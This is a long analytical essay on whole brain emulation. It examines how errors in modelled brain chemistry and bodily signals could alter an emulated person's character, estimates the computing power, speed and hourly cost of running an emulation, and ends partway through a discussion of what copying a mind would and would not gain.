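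Character can also change a great deal when thinking and speech do not. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a successful accountant who had lost parts of both frontal lobes in an operation for a tumour. His intelligence scores stayed well above average, but he lost several jobs, went bankrupt, divorced twice and could spend hours deciding where to eat. Another patient, known as S.M., lost both amygdalae, small structures deep in the temporal lobes, to a rare disease. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to a shop selling snakes and spiders, showed her horror films and led her through a haunted house, and she showed no fear. An accurate scan would preserve these regions, but an emulation that reproduced them badly could pass tests of intelligence and conversation and still lack its source's judgment or fear.

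### How far the comparison with drugs holds

The human evidence supports the memo's main prediction, that modest errors would produce a recognisable but altered person, but it doesn't show that the errors have to be in the update rules. Benzodiazepines impair memory formation by directly strengthening inhibition, which is a change in fast signalling. Antidepressants raise serotonin within hours but usually take weeks to relieve depression, which suggests that slower adaptation also matters. An emulation with perfect learning rules could therefore still have the wrong temper if its receptors responded too strongly.

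Comparing an emulation to someone on a drug may also be too optimistic. A living brain partly compensates for a drug, because neurons that fire too much or too little adjust their own sensitivity. An emulation can do this only if its makers have included the rules for that adjustment, in which case it might tolerate many mistakes. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a small circuit that drives stomach movements in crabs and lobsters. Over 400,000 of them, with very different synapses and cells, produced a rhythm close to the natural one. However, an emulation that adjusts itself until its activity is healthy might end up with a healthy temperament that differs from the source's.

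Engineers could try to correct such errors by comparing the emulation's personality scores with the source's pre-scan scores and adjusting the chemistry until they matched. The usual questionnaires give five main scores, but the brain has more than 200 neuromodulators, so many different settings would produce the same scores. An emulation could match all five scores and still behave unlike the source under stress or after a bereavement. Measuring more of the source's brain chemistry would help. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that ordinary microscopes can resolve synapses, can label up to about 20 kinds of molecule by staining the same tissue repeatedly, but serotonin alone acts on about 14 types of receptor.

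### Where the brain stores old memories

An emulation could use an accurate memory of a betrayal even if it felt too little anger about it. Evidence suggests that long-term memories depend less than moods do on the brain's chemical state at any moment. According to *Structural brain preservation*, patients whom surgeons cool until the brain's electrical activity stops keep their long-term memories and personality with little change, as did the people who recovered from near-drowning in cold water. In animals, drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if researchers give them around the time of training, but not six or more days later.

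In *What are memories made of?*, a survey by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and co-authors, 70.5% of respondents located long-term memories mainly in neural connections and synaptic strengths. The 312 responses came from 33 specialists in memory traces and 279 people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. Only 45.6% thought it possible, even in principle, to read a specific memory from a complete static record of a brain that included its molecules, while 32.1% disagreed. When asked what else might be needed, 46.5% chose measurements of changing neural activity.

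The respondents also estimated the probability that an animal's brain, chemically preserved under ideal conditions, would keep enough information to decode at least some memories. Their answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median of 41% represents neither group well. The median probability that an emulation would reproduce the animal's long-term memories was 40% if researchers had recordings only from other members of the species, and 62% if they had also recorded from that animal. The 22-point difference suggests that many respondents think a brain's structure would not fully reveal how that individual's cells behave. The memo, by contrast, assumes that most differences between people are in the wiring.

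Only 12.1% of the specialists and 7.3% of the others responded, but the invitation didn't mention emulation, so enthusiasts had no special reason to take part. The specialists were less optimistic about decoding memories, with a median of 30% against the others' 50%, but that difference could be due to chance. The survey didn't separate memories of events from skills or ask about temperament.

Faulty learning rules could still damage old memories. In 2000 Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux trained rats to fear a sound, reminded them of it up to two weeks later, and then injected the amygdala with a drug that blocks protein production. The rats lost the fear, but rats that received the drug without the reminder kept it. Later attempts to find similar effects have had mixed results. If recalling a memory does make the brain store it again, an emulation with faulty rules would do the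 most damage to the memories it recalled most often.

### Signals from the body

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that an emulation needs the brain and some of the body, but not all of it. Hunger, for example, depends partly on leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. In 2002 Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues described three severely obese children whose bodies made no working leptin. Leptin injections reduced what they ate at a test meal by 45% to 84%. The brain treats a lack of leptin as a sign of starvation, so an emulation whose makers simply left it out might be ravenous however much virtual food it ate.

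Leaving out pain would have slower effects. In 2006, James Cox and colleagues described six Pakistani children who had never felt pain because of mutations in a single gene that pain-sensing nerves need. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting them. An adult's emulation would start with the caution its source had learned, but it might gradually become reckless if nothing ever hurt. Leaving out the body would not guarantee freedom from pain either, since a 2020 review by Katleho Limakatso and colleagues estimated that 64% of amputees feel pain in the missing limb.

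Signals from the heart and lungs can cause fear. In 2023 Brian Hsueh and colleagues used light to speed up the hearts of mice, which then became more cautious in risky surroundings. S.M., the woman whom snakes and horror films couldn't frighten, and two other patients with the same kind of brain damage panicked when Feinstein's team had them breathe air high in carbon dioxide. This doesn't mean the heart holds a person's character. Transplant surgeons cut the nerves that connect the heart to the brain, yet when Brigitta Bunzel and colleagues questioned 47 recipients in 1992, 79% said their personality hadn't changed. Most of the others attributed the change to nearly dying.

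Spinal injuries offer a broader test, but the results conflict. George Hohmann interviewed 25 injured men in 1966 and found that many reported weaker fear and anger than before, especially those with injuries high in the spine. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher found no general loss of emotion, and some participants reported stronger feelings than before. Both studies relied on memory. A spinal injury also leaves much of the body's communication with the brain intact, because hormones travel in the blood and the vagus nerve carries signals from the heart and gut without passing through the spinal cord. These cases therefore support Sandberg and Bostrom's view that an emulation can do without most of the body's nerves, but they don't show that it could do without any bodily signals.

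A virtual body with typical hormone levels, heartbeat and pain would probably give an emulation normal human drives. Matching the original person's appetite or sexual desire would require measurements of her body, most of which doctors could take while she was alive. Bodily signals are therefore easier to supply than the settings of synapses deep in her brain.

The table sorts traits by the carrier that seems most important for each, though most traits need all three.

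| Trait | Main carrier | Evidence | Likely result of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old memories and knowledge | Wiring, including synaptic strengths | Memories survive electrical silence; most surveyed neuroscientists agree | Gaps or false memories |
| Skills such as typing or riding a bicycle | Wiring, partly in the spinal cord | Molaison learned a skill without remembering the practice | Clumsiness until the model readapts |
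| Grudges and attachments | Wiring for whom they concern, chemistry for how strong they feel | Inferred from memory and drug studies | The right person, with too much or too little feeling |
| Planning fallacy and overconfidence | Unknown, perhaps wiring | No direct test | Estimates better or worse than the source's |
| Ability to learn | Chemistry and learning rules | Sedatives and sleep loss impair new memories | Amnesia, or lessons from coincidences |
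| Anxiety and sociability | Chemistry and learning rules | Strong in one trial of depressed patients, weak in healthy people | A calmer, colder or more anxious person |
| Self-control | Chemistry and learning rules, with earlier personality | Several large but non-randomised studies of Parkinson's patients | Compulsive gambling, spending or eating |
| Hunger | Bodily signals | Leptin treatment in three children | Constant hunger, or none |
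| Sexual desire | Bodily signals and brain chemistry | Randomised trials of testosterone | Stronger or weaker desire |
| Caution about injury | Bodily signals at first, then wiring | Children who cannot feel pain | Gradual loss of caution |

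## How fast an emulation could run

The chemistry and learning rules that shape a person's character also affect how fast her emulation could run, because each one the model includes adds computation. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson takes 1,000 times human speed as typical, while the 2026 LessWrong memo puts the limit at about 5 times on clusters of current processors. The largest simulation so far had as many neurons as a human brain, though much simpler ones, and took up to two minutes to compute one second of activity.

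### The case for very fast emulations

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the speeds of brain and computer components. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a 2-gigahertz processor runs through two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, and light travels 2.5 million times as fast.

Slow signals also limit the size of a brain. If a signal must be able to travel between any two parts and back within ten milliseconds, a brain made of nerve fibres can't be more than about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic one could be as big as a dwarf planet. Bostrom adds in a note that a millionfold speed-up over human brains is physically possible. He offers these figures as advantages of digital hardware in general, and doesn't claim that the first emulations would run nearly that fast.

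Hanson expects the hourly cost of running an emulation to be proportional to its speed over a wide range, so its speed would depend mostly on its owner's budget. He argues that operators can divide an emulation among many processors because a brain's neurons all work at the same time. With twice as many processors, each has half as many neurons to update and finishes each step in half the time. The hardware costs twice as much per hour, but the emulation lives through twice as much subjective time, so each subjective hour costs the same.

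### Why fast parts don't make a fast emulation

A simple processor does about one operation, such as an addition, per clock tick. Working out what a neuron does next takes many operations, even when the neuron doesn't fire, so a clock tick is not equivalent to a spike.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated how much computing a moderately detailed model would need. In this model, each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and each synapse briefly weakens or strengthens with use. The program recalculates everything every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per second of simulated brain activity. According to the memo, which takes its figures from the report's data files, each neuron needs 345 operations per step and each synapse eight.

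A brain with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses has an average of about 2,000 synapses per neuron. One neuron and its synapses therefore need about 16,000 operations per step, or 160 million per second of brain time. A 2-gigahertz processor that did one operation per tick and ran only this neuron would reach a speed factor of about 12. Running the whole brain at that speed would take 86 billion such processors.

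The advantage in signal speed shrinks too, because computers are bigger than brains. A signal at 120 metres per second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.25 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre, which travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, crosses a 100-metre data centre in 0.0005 milliseconds. The crossing is 2,500 times faster, a thousandth of the advantage that Bostrom's comparison suggests. Most nerve fibres are much slower than 120 metres per second, which increases the computer's advantage, but switches and software add delays, and a message between processors in a large cluster typically takes at least 0.001 milliseconds.

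Smaller and more specialised machines could recover some of these losses. Bostrom's figures are a useful guide to what physics allows, but not to how fast a particular machine would run a particular brain.

### How much computing a human brain would need

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed at each of the roadmap's levels of detail by multiplying the number of parts in the model, the operations each part needs per step, and the number of steps per second. At level 6, for example, the model tracks 10¹⁸ chemical concentrations. With 1,000 operations per concentration at each step and 10,000 steps a second, it needs 10²⁵ FLOP/s to run at human speed.

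The last column of the table shows how long each level would take on El Capitan, a supercomputer in California that has reached 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on a standard test. The times assume that the machine always runs at that speed and that moving data takes no time.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s at human speed | Memory in terabytes | El Capitan's time for one second of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
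| 3. Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 0.0006 seconds |
| 4. Spiking network | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 0.6 seconds |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10,000 | 1.6 hours |
| 6. Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ | 67 days |
| 7. Proteome | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ | 1.8 years |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ | 18 years |
| 9. Location of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ | 18,000 years |
| 10. Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | About 10¹⁷ years |

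Sandberg and Bostrom call these estimates "quite debatable". The level 4 figure looks ten times too low by their own method, since 10¹⁵ connections, ten operations each and 1,000 steps a second multiply to 10¹⁹. That difference matters little, because moving from level 4 to level 6 multiplies the computing by ten million. Most of the workshop participants polled expected the level of detail needed to lie between those two. Within that range, an emulation on a machine like El Capitan could run faster than a person or could need two months to simulate a single second.

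Other published estimates vary just as widely. AI Impacts (2015) found figures from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Some of this spread comes from researchers answering different questions. Carlsmith's central estimate in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) is that matching the brain's abilities would take about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A machine could match a woman's ability to write contracts without reproducing how she does it, so this figure is a poor guide to how much computation emulating her would take.

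The 2025 report has a narrower range because it covers only two kinds of model, one with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, like those in the fly model of Shiu and colleagues, and one with the five-compartment neurons described above. The Asimov Press essay says a human brain made of the simpler neurons would need about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) and 20,000 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. The memo's figure for the more detailed model is only slightly higher, at 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, because synapses account for about 98% of that model's computing and simplifying the neurons therefore saves very little. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for level 5 is about 700 times higher because they assumed roughly 10,000 compartments per neuron.

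Neither of the 2025 models includes neuromodulators or long-term plasticity. The memo estimates that adding long-term plasticity would roughly double the computation and memory required. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for adding hundreds of neuromodulators, although an emulation may need many of them to have its source's temperament.

An emulation needs much less computation if it updates synapses only when spikes arrive. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program that updates every synapse 10,000 times a second makes most of those updates when no spike has arrived. An event-driven program waits for a spike, then calculates in one step how the synapse has changed since the last one. This takes about 100 operations per spike, according to the memo. If each synapse receives one spike a second, all 170 trillion together need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The neurons still need 3 ×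 10¹⁷ FLOP/s because the program has to track their changing voltages continuously. The total is about 44 times lower than before, and the neurons now account for 95% of it.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected no such saving. They assumed that each neuron has 10,000 synapses, so even at one spike per synapse per second, a new spike reaches it every 0.1 milliseconds on average. An event-driven program then has to update the neuron as often as one that runs on a fixed clock. The two estimates don't conflict, because the 44-fold saving applies only to programs that had been updating idle synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom compared event-driven programs with clock-driven ones that already skip those synapses.

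### A time budget for each step

The memo's speed limit comes from a simple calculation. The writer worked on the memo with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and says that the ideas are human but that Claude mostly wrote the appendices. Those appendices contain the detailed hardware estimates, so the calculation is worth redoing.

Each step covers 0.1 milliseconds, or 100 microseconds, of brain time. At a speed factor of N, the computer has to finish each step in

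100 / N microseconds

The memo assumes a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, so each GPU would simulate 4.3 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons. At 345 operations per neuron, each GPU must do about 1.5 billion operations per step. An H100 can do at most about 130 trillion operations a second at the low numerical precision the memo assumes, so updating the neurons alone would take at least 11.4 microseconds per step.

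At a speed factor of 5, each step has to finish in 20 microseconds, which leaves almost 9 microseconds for synapses and messages between GPUs. At a factor of 10, each step has only 10 microseconds, which isn't enough time even for the neurons. At Hanson's factor of 1,000, each step has a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels only 30 metres.

This arithmetic is correct, but the cluster has too little memory. The memo estimates that the state of the synapses, including what they need for long-term learning, takes up 3 to 5 petabytes. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 20,000 of them hold only 1.6 petabytes. Storing the synapses would take between 37,500 and 62,500 H100s. The memo narrows this gap by assuming that engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses, though it notes that nobody has tested this in a detailed brain model. Deleting them might also erase some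 of the source's memories.

The corrected number of GPUs, 40,000, makes the emulation more expensive but also allows it to run faster. Each GPU processes half as many neurons, which takes 5.7 microseconds, so a speed factor of 10 would be possible after all.

Memory traffic has the opposite effect. According to the memo, handling one spike at one synapse moves 64 bytes in and out of memory. At one spike per synapse per second, the whole brain moves about 11 petabytes for each second of brain time. The memory of 20,000 H100s can move 60 petabytes a second, enough for a speed factor of 5.5. But GPUs reach that peak rate only when they read long runs of neighbouring data. Spikes arrive at scattered places in memory, which by the memo's estimate would cut the rate to between 10% and 30% of the peak and the speed factor to between 0.5 and 1.7. With 40,000 GPUs, the speed factor would be between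 1 and 3.

The memo's figures therefore support its headline claim, that emulations would run at roughly human speed, better than they support its limit of 5. Even human speed assumes that neurons fire about once a second on average. Zanichelli and colleagues put the usual baseline in human cortex and hippocampus at 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, and an average of 3 would cut the speed by two-thirds.

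### What sets the limit

These results apply to GPUs, which keep most of their data in memory chips beside the processor. The connection between the two has improved much more slowly than the processor. Zanichelli and colleagues report that over the past two decades, peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates make arithmetic about 59,000 times faster, memory about 110 times and connections between chips about 29 times. Brain models need relatively little arithmetic for each piece of data, so they benefit less from faster arithmetic than from faster memory and connections.

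The memo also assumes that every GPU must wait for all the others after each step. They could synchronize less often, because a spike usually takes about a millisecond to affect another neuron. If every signal between GPUs takes at least that long, each GPU can compute ten steps before it needs data from the others. Gap junctions have almost no delay, but they mostly connect nearby neurons, which programmers can put on the same GPU.

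A formula shows how far Hanson's proportional costs would extend. Suppose that one step of the whole brain takes W microseconds of work when a single GPU does all of it, that P GPUs share the work, and that exchanging messages adds a fixed delay of L microseconds per step. The time for each step is

T = W / P + L

and the speed factor is 100 / T. The cost of a subjective hour is proportional to the number of GPUs multiplied by the time each step takes:

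P × T = W + L × P

As long as L × P is much smaller than W, adding GPUs makes the emulation faster and leaves the cost of a subjective hour almost unchanged, as Hanson says. In the memo's example, W is about 230,000 microseconds, counting only the arithmetic for the neurons. If L is one microsecond, the cost of a subjective hour doubles by the time P reaches 230,000. The speed factor is then 50, and more GPUs could not raise it above 100. Exchanging messages only every ten steps cuts L to 0.1 microseconds per step. The cost then doubles at 2.3 million GPUs, where the speed factor is 500, and the limit on the speed factor rises to 1,000.

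Hanson is therefore right that cost is proportional to speed over a range of speeds, even on existing hardware. But his typical emulation would run at the fast end of that range, where the last increases in speed cost the most. Cost also stops being proportional at low speeds, because an emulation's synapses occupy the same amount of memory however slowly it runs. An owner who slowed it down to save money would still have to pay for that memory.

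Special-purpose chips could change both W and L. Neuromorphic chips store synapses next to the circuits that use them and do most of their work only when spikes arrive. The largest such machine that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Intel's Hala Point, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A human brain's neurons would fit on about 75 of these machines, but its synapses would need more than 1,300. Intel says Hala Point can run its full set of neurons 20 times faster than a human brain, but that figure is for simple neurons in one machine, and connecting 1,300 machines would add delays.

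Anton 3 is a supercomputer built only to simulate molecules. Its designers reported in 2021 that it ran many simulations of biological molecules over 100 times faster than any general-purpose supercomputer. Like brain models, these simulations have many parts that interact at every tiny step. If specialised hardware achieved the same gain for an emulation that already ran at roughly human speed, the emulation would run at about 100 times human speed. Engineers would first have to know which equations to build into the chips, because such a machine is hard to change if a missing neuromodulator turns out to matter.

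Simpler equations can also speed up an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a comparison by Eugene Izhikevich in which the standard ion-channel model of a neuron takes 1,200 operations per millisecond, while a two-variable model takes 13 and reproduces at least as many firing patterns. In an event-driven program, where neurons account for most of the arithmetic, switching to the simpler model would remove almost all of the 11.4 microseconds in the memo's budget. However, Izhikevich's count leaves out dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that his model can need hundreds of operations per millisecond for accurate results. The simpler model also wouldn't reduce memory traffic from the synapses.

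Engineers might go further and train a smaller artificial network to imitate the emulation. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s were enough, 20,000 H100s could in principle run this network more than 1,000 times faster than a person. According to the memo, this might work for the next few seconds of behaviour but probably not for months or years, because the emulation might first have to live through those years to produce the training data. The smaller network would also be a simulation, not an emulation, so it would lack the main reason to expect that it would inherit human character.

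A virtual world would add little to the computing needed for a detailed model. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a virtual world convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second at human speed. It would have to speed up with the emulation, but it would still need less than 1% as much computing as the event-driven model described above. But for a network that needed only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the virtual world would be a large part of the total.

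### Measured speeds

When Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed brain simulations in 2008, most ran between a hundred and a thousand times slower than biological brains. One with 22 million six-compartment neurons took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. Another, with eight million simpler neurons that could learn, was only ten times slower than real time. Izhikevich had run a model with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 ordinary processors, taking 50 days to simulate one second. The model fit in memory only because the program generated each connection when needed instead of storing it. This method wouldn't work for an emulation, because a particular person's connections can't be regenerated from a general rule.

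Sandberg and Bostrom thought these speeds mostly reflected research habits. Scientists choose the largest model that fits on their computer, and they need only a few seconds of activity, so they have little reason to make it run fast. They expected even early emulations to run close to real time.

Human-scale runs since then have been slower. In 2021 Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a cerebellum with 68 billion neurons on Japan's K computer, 578 times slower than real time. In 2024 Lu and colleagues at Fudan University ran a model of 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs, between 65 and 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. The Asimov Press essay attributes the slowness mainly to communication, because GPUs spent their time waiting for data from one another. Research habits are therefore only part of the explanation.

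The Fudan run also provides a check on the memo. Its model had 47.8 trillion synapses and fired at average rates of 7 to 30 spikes a second. If the slowest run was the one with the most spikes, each GPU handled between about 370 million and 860 million spikes at synapses per second of clock time. In the memo's cluster, each GPU would have to handle 42 billion at a speed factor of 5, which is 50 to 115 times as many as in the Fudan run. At human speed, each would have to handle 10 to 23 times as many. The H100 has five times as much memory as the chips in the Fudan cluster, and better software would help, so human speed looks achievable for a model this simple, but a speed factor of 5 would take a much larger improvement.

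More detailed models run more slowly for their size. In 2025 Rin Kuriyama and colleagues simulated an entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with about nine million neurons, each divided into compartments, and 26 billion synapses. Fugaku can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations a second, according to the Allen Institute, which supplied the data on cell types and connections. Simulating one second of activity took about 32 seconds. A human brain has more than 9,000 times as many neurons, so at the same rate per neuron Fugaku would need about three and a half days to simulate one second.

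Simulations of small networks can already run faster than biology. A widely used test models the roughly 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses beneath a square millimetre of cortex. In 2023 Kevin Kauth and colleagues in Aachen ran it 20 times faster than real time on a cluster of FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rearrange. This is the best evidence that digital hardware can exceed human speed with a realistic number of synapses per neuron. But a human brain has over a million times as many neurons, and the delays between chips grow with the size of the machine.

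In 2025 Felix Wang and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories put the wiring map of an entire fruit fly brain on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 neuromorphic chips. They reported that the simulation ran orders of magnitude faster than on conventional computers, and that the speed advantage grew when fewer neurons were active. A real brain's wiring is much less regular than that of most test networks, so it is harder to fit on a chip. The model neurons, however, were simple integrate-and-fire units.

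The highest speed factors come from analogue chips, in which a circuit behaves like a neuron instead of calculating what a neuron would do. In a real neuron, the time the voltage takes to respond depends on

τ = C / g

where C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and g is how easily current leaks through it. A chip can have a much smaller ratio of C to g, so its voltage changes in microseconds instead of milliseconds. The BrainScaleS-2 chip from Heidelberg University runs about 1,000 times faster than biology in this way. Each chip has 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses.

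Model neurons on BrainScaleS-2 can run at Hanson's typical speed, but it would take about 170 million chips to supply a brain's 86 billion neurons. At Hanson's speed, a one-microsecond delay between chips would equal a millisecond of brain time, about as long as a spike takes to cross a synapse. Analogue circuits also vary slightly, so engineers would have to calibrate each one before it could represent a particular neuron in a particular person's brain.

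| Model | Size | Detail | Hardware | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion neurons, 5.4 trillion synapses | Simple spiking neurons, statistical wiring | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 1/578 |
| Human-scale brain, 2024 | 86 billion neurons, 47.8 trillion synapses | Simple spiking neurons, wiring estimated from brain scans | 14,012 GPUs | 1/119 to 1/65 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | About 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses | Neurons with compartments and ion channels | Fugaku | About 1/32 |
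| Square millimetre of cortex, 2023 | 77,000 neurons, 300 million synapses | Simple spiking neurons, statistical wiring | FPGA cluster | 20 |
| Fruit fly brain, 2025 | 140,000 neurons, 50 million synapses | Simple spiking neurons, real wiring map | 12 Loihi 2 chips | Orders of magnitude faster than conventional computers |
| BrainScaleS-2 | 512 neurons, 131,000 synapses per chip | Analogue spiking neurons | One analogue chip | About 1,000 |

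### What an hour would cost

The memo assumes that renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, so its cluster of 20,000 would cost $40,000 an hour. Each subjective hour would therefore cost $40,000 if the emulation ran at human speed, or $8,000 at five times human speed. The memo compares the cost per subjective hour with about $200 an hour for a senior professional.

With memory traffic included, a subjective hour costs about $24,000 to $73,000, depending on how efficiently the GPUs can read scattered data. The cost is the same with 40,000 GPUs as with 60,000, because the larger cluster costs 50% more and runs 50% faster. Hanson's rule therefore holds here, but a subjective hour costs 120 to 360 times what the professional charges.

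Falling prices could close this gap. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that computing power per dollar grew tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. At that pace the emulation would cost no more than the professional in about 8 to 16 years. But the memory connection limits the emulation's speed, and it improves only 1.6-fold every two years. At that rate, if the rent for each GPU stayed the same, closing the gap would take 20 to 25 years.

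Special-purpose machines might shorten it. Each Hala Point uses at most 2.6 kilowatts, so the 1,300 or so needed to hold a human brain's synapses would use about 3.5 megawatts. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $350 an hour. With the 20-fold speedup Intel claims, that would be less than $20 per subjective hour. This estimate leaves out the price of the machines and the network between them, and it holds only if very simple neurons are enough to reproduce a person.

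## What speed, copying and saved states would add, and what they would not

If engineers bring these costs down and run an emulation at Hanson's typical rate of 1,000 times human speed, it would live through about 2.7 subjective years every day and finish a 50-year career in 18 days. Its operator could also copy, save and pause it. The emulation would still have the memories, habits and errors it inherited, so it would gain only the advantages a human mind could have without becoming a different kind of mind.

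### Faster, more numerous and better minds

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could surpass ours, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of his book. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and is especially good at tasks they can divide among themselves. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. Fast hardware and copying would make emulations faster and more numerous, but not better in this last sense. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living.

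Unlike a dog, a person with enough paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, so in principle a fast enough emulation could do whatever a better mind could. But an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed and doing one sum per subjective second would do only 1,000 sums per real second, while a single H100 GPU can do about 130 trillion. The emulation would do better to run the program on a computer, as people do now.

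Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) gives a longer list that covers both emulations and artificial intelligences designed from scratch. He says that nearly all the advantages except speed and copying depend on how easy the mind is to modify. The table applies his list to an unedited emulation.

| Advantage | What an unedited emulation would gain |
|---|---|
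| Faster thinking | All of it, if the hardware is fast enough |
| More parallel power and memory | More speed or more copies, but no larger working memory |
| Better algorithms | None in its own thinking |
| New mental modules | None |
| Control over motivation | Relief from fatigue, by restoring a rested copy |
| Copying | All of it, as far as the hardware allows |
| Perfect co-operation | Some, among copies willing to sacrifice themselves |
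| Better communication | Fewer misunderstandings between copies of one person |
| Transfer of skills | Only by copying the whole person |
| Freedom from human biases | None |

The advantages an emulation would lack could matter more than speed. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. An emulation could use better algorithms as tools, but its own thinking would benefit only from the hardware. It would also lack anything like the "codic cortex" proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a module that would recognise two differently written programs as the same, much as people see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light.

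### Waiting for the rest of the world

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law, which Sotala quotes, to work out how much faster a program runs on many processors. The same formula applies to a fast mind. If waiting for people or experiments takes up a share w of a task, and the emulation does everything else N times faster, the whole task goes faster by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w) / N)

A biologist might spend 90 days of a 100-day project thinking and writing, and the other 10 waiting for cells to grow. Her emulation would finish the project in 19 days at a speed factor of 10, in 10.9 days at 100 and in 10.1 days at 1,000. Because a tenth of the project is waiting, no speed factor could make it more than ten times faster. An emulation running at 1,000 could finish a year's work 500 times faster than its source only if waiting took up no more than about a thousandth of that work, or two hours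 in a 2,000-hour working year.

Ten days of cell growth would last 27 subjective years at this speed, and the emulation could use that time to plan the next experiment very carefully. Sotala mentions John Gustafson's similar observation from 1988 that people with more processors tend to take on larger problems instead of solving the old ones sooner. If better planning made some experiments unnecessary, the gain could exceed tenfold. But without new data, the emulation would probably achieve much less in that time than 27 years of research would.

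The same limit applies to a "speed explosion", in which fast researchers design faster computers, which make the researchers faster still. If a new generation of chips took a year to design and a year to build and test, infinitely fast designers would only cut the total from two years to one. Hanson likewise argues that the speed of emulations should not increase economic growth much. He expects their economy to grow fast mainly because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines.

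According to Sotala, a mind that is only 10% faster gains more than an extra month each year, enough to outcompete an equally skilled rival. Such an advantage is more plausible in programming than in biology. Hanson expects emulated programmers and managers to run fast, and imagines a very fast individual or small team spending a subjective lifetime on one piece of software.

### Copying a trained worker

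Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, according to figures Sotala cites, and many people need further training after that. If a lawyer takes 25 years to reach the point where she can do useful work, copying her emulation a thousand times would save 25,000 years of upbringing and education.

Copying an emulation could take seconds or hours, depending on the connection. The LessWrong memo's lower estimate puts an emulation's size at about 3 petabytes. If 40,000 processors in one data centre each sent a share of that over a 400-gigabit-per-second link, the transfer would take about a second and a half. Sending it to another city over a single terabit-per-second line would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. An emulated colleague running at a speed factor of 1,000 would experience that wait as about nine months.

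Hardware also limits the number of copies. Sotala estimates that one digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked personal computers, assuming computers 100 times as powerful as those of 2012 and a mind that needs only 10¹³ FLOP/s. That estimate might hold for an efficient artificial intelligence, but an emulation that needed 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, as the event-driven model would, couldn't run even one copy at human speed on the same network.

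### Why a thousand copies would repeat one person's mistakes

Averaging many people's estimates usually gives a better answer than asking one person, because their errors partly cancel out. Copies of one person would make similar errors. Let s² be the variance of one copy's error, a measure of how widely it scatters, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. The variance of the average of n estimates is

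s² [r + (1 − r) / n]

If the copies' errors were independent (a correlation of r = 0), a thousand copies would cut the variance to a thousandth. At r = 0.8 they would cut it by only about a fifth, and adding more copies would hardly help. Two people whose errors had a correlation below 0.6 would do better than the thousand copies.

Nobody knows what r would be for emulations, but people who answer the same question twice provide a clue. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to guess facts about the world, then asked them to guess again either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from somebody else, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much. Copies would therefore probably become more useful to one another as their experiences diverged.

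Averaging the copies' estimates would not remove an error that they all make in the same direction. If the programmer with the planning fallacy allows 70 days for a 100-day project, her copies would too, and the average of a thousand estimates would still be 70. An employer who wanted better judgment should instead copy several different people. Hanson expects emulation work teams to combine different thinking styles and sources of information.

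Shared errors do less harm when the copies can divide up a search and check the results. A thousand copies could each search a different part of a program for a fault, and only one would have to find it. They would miss only the kinds of fault that the original always overlooked.

### Resting, trying again and pausing

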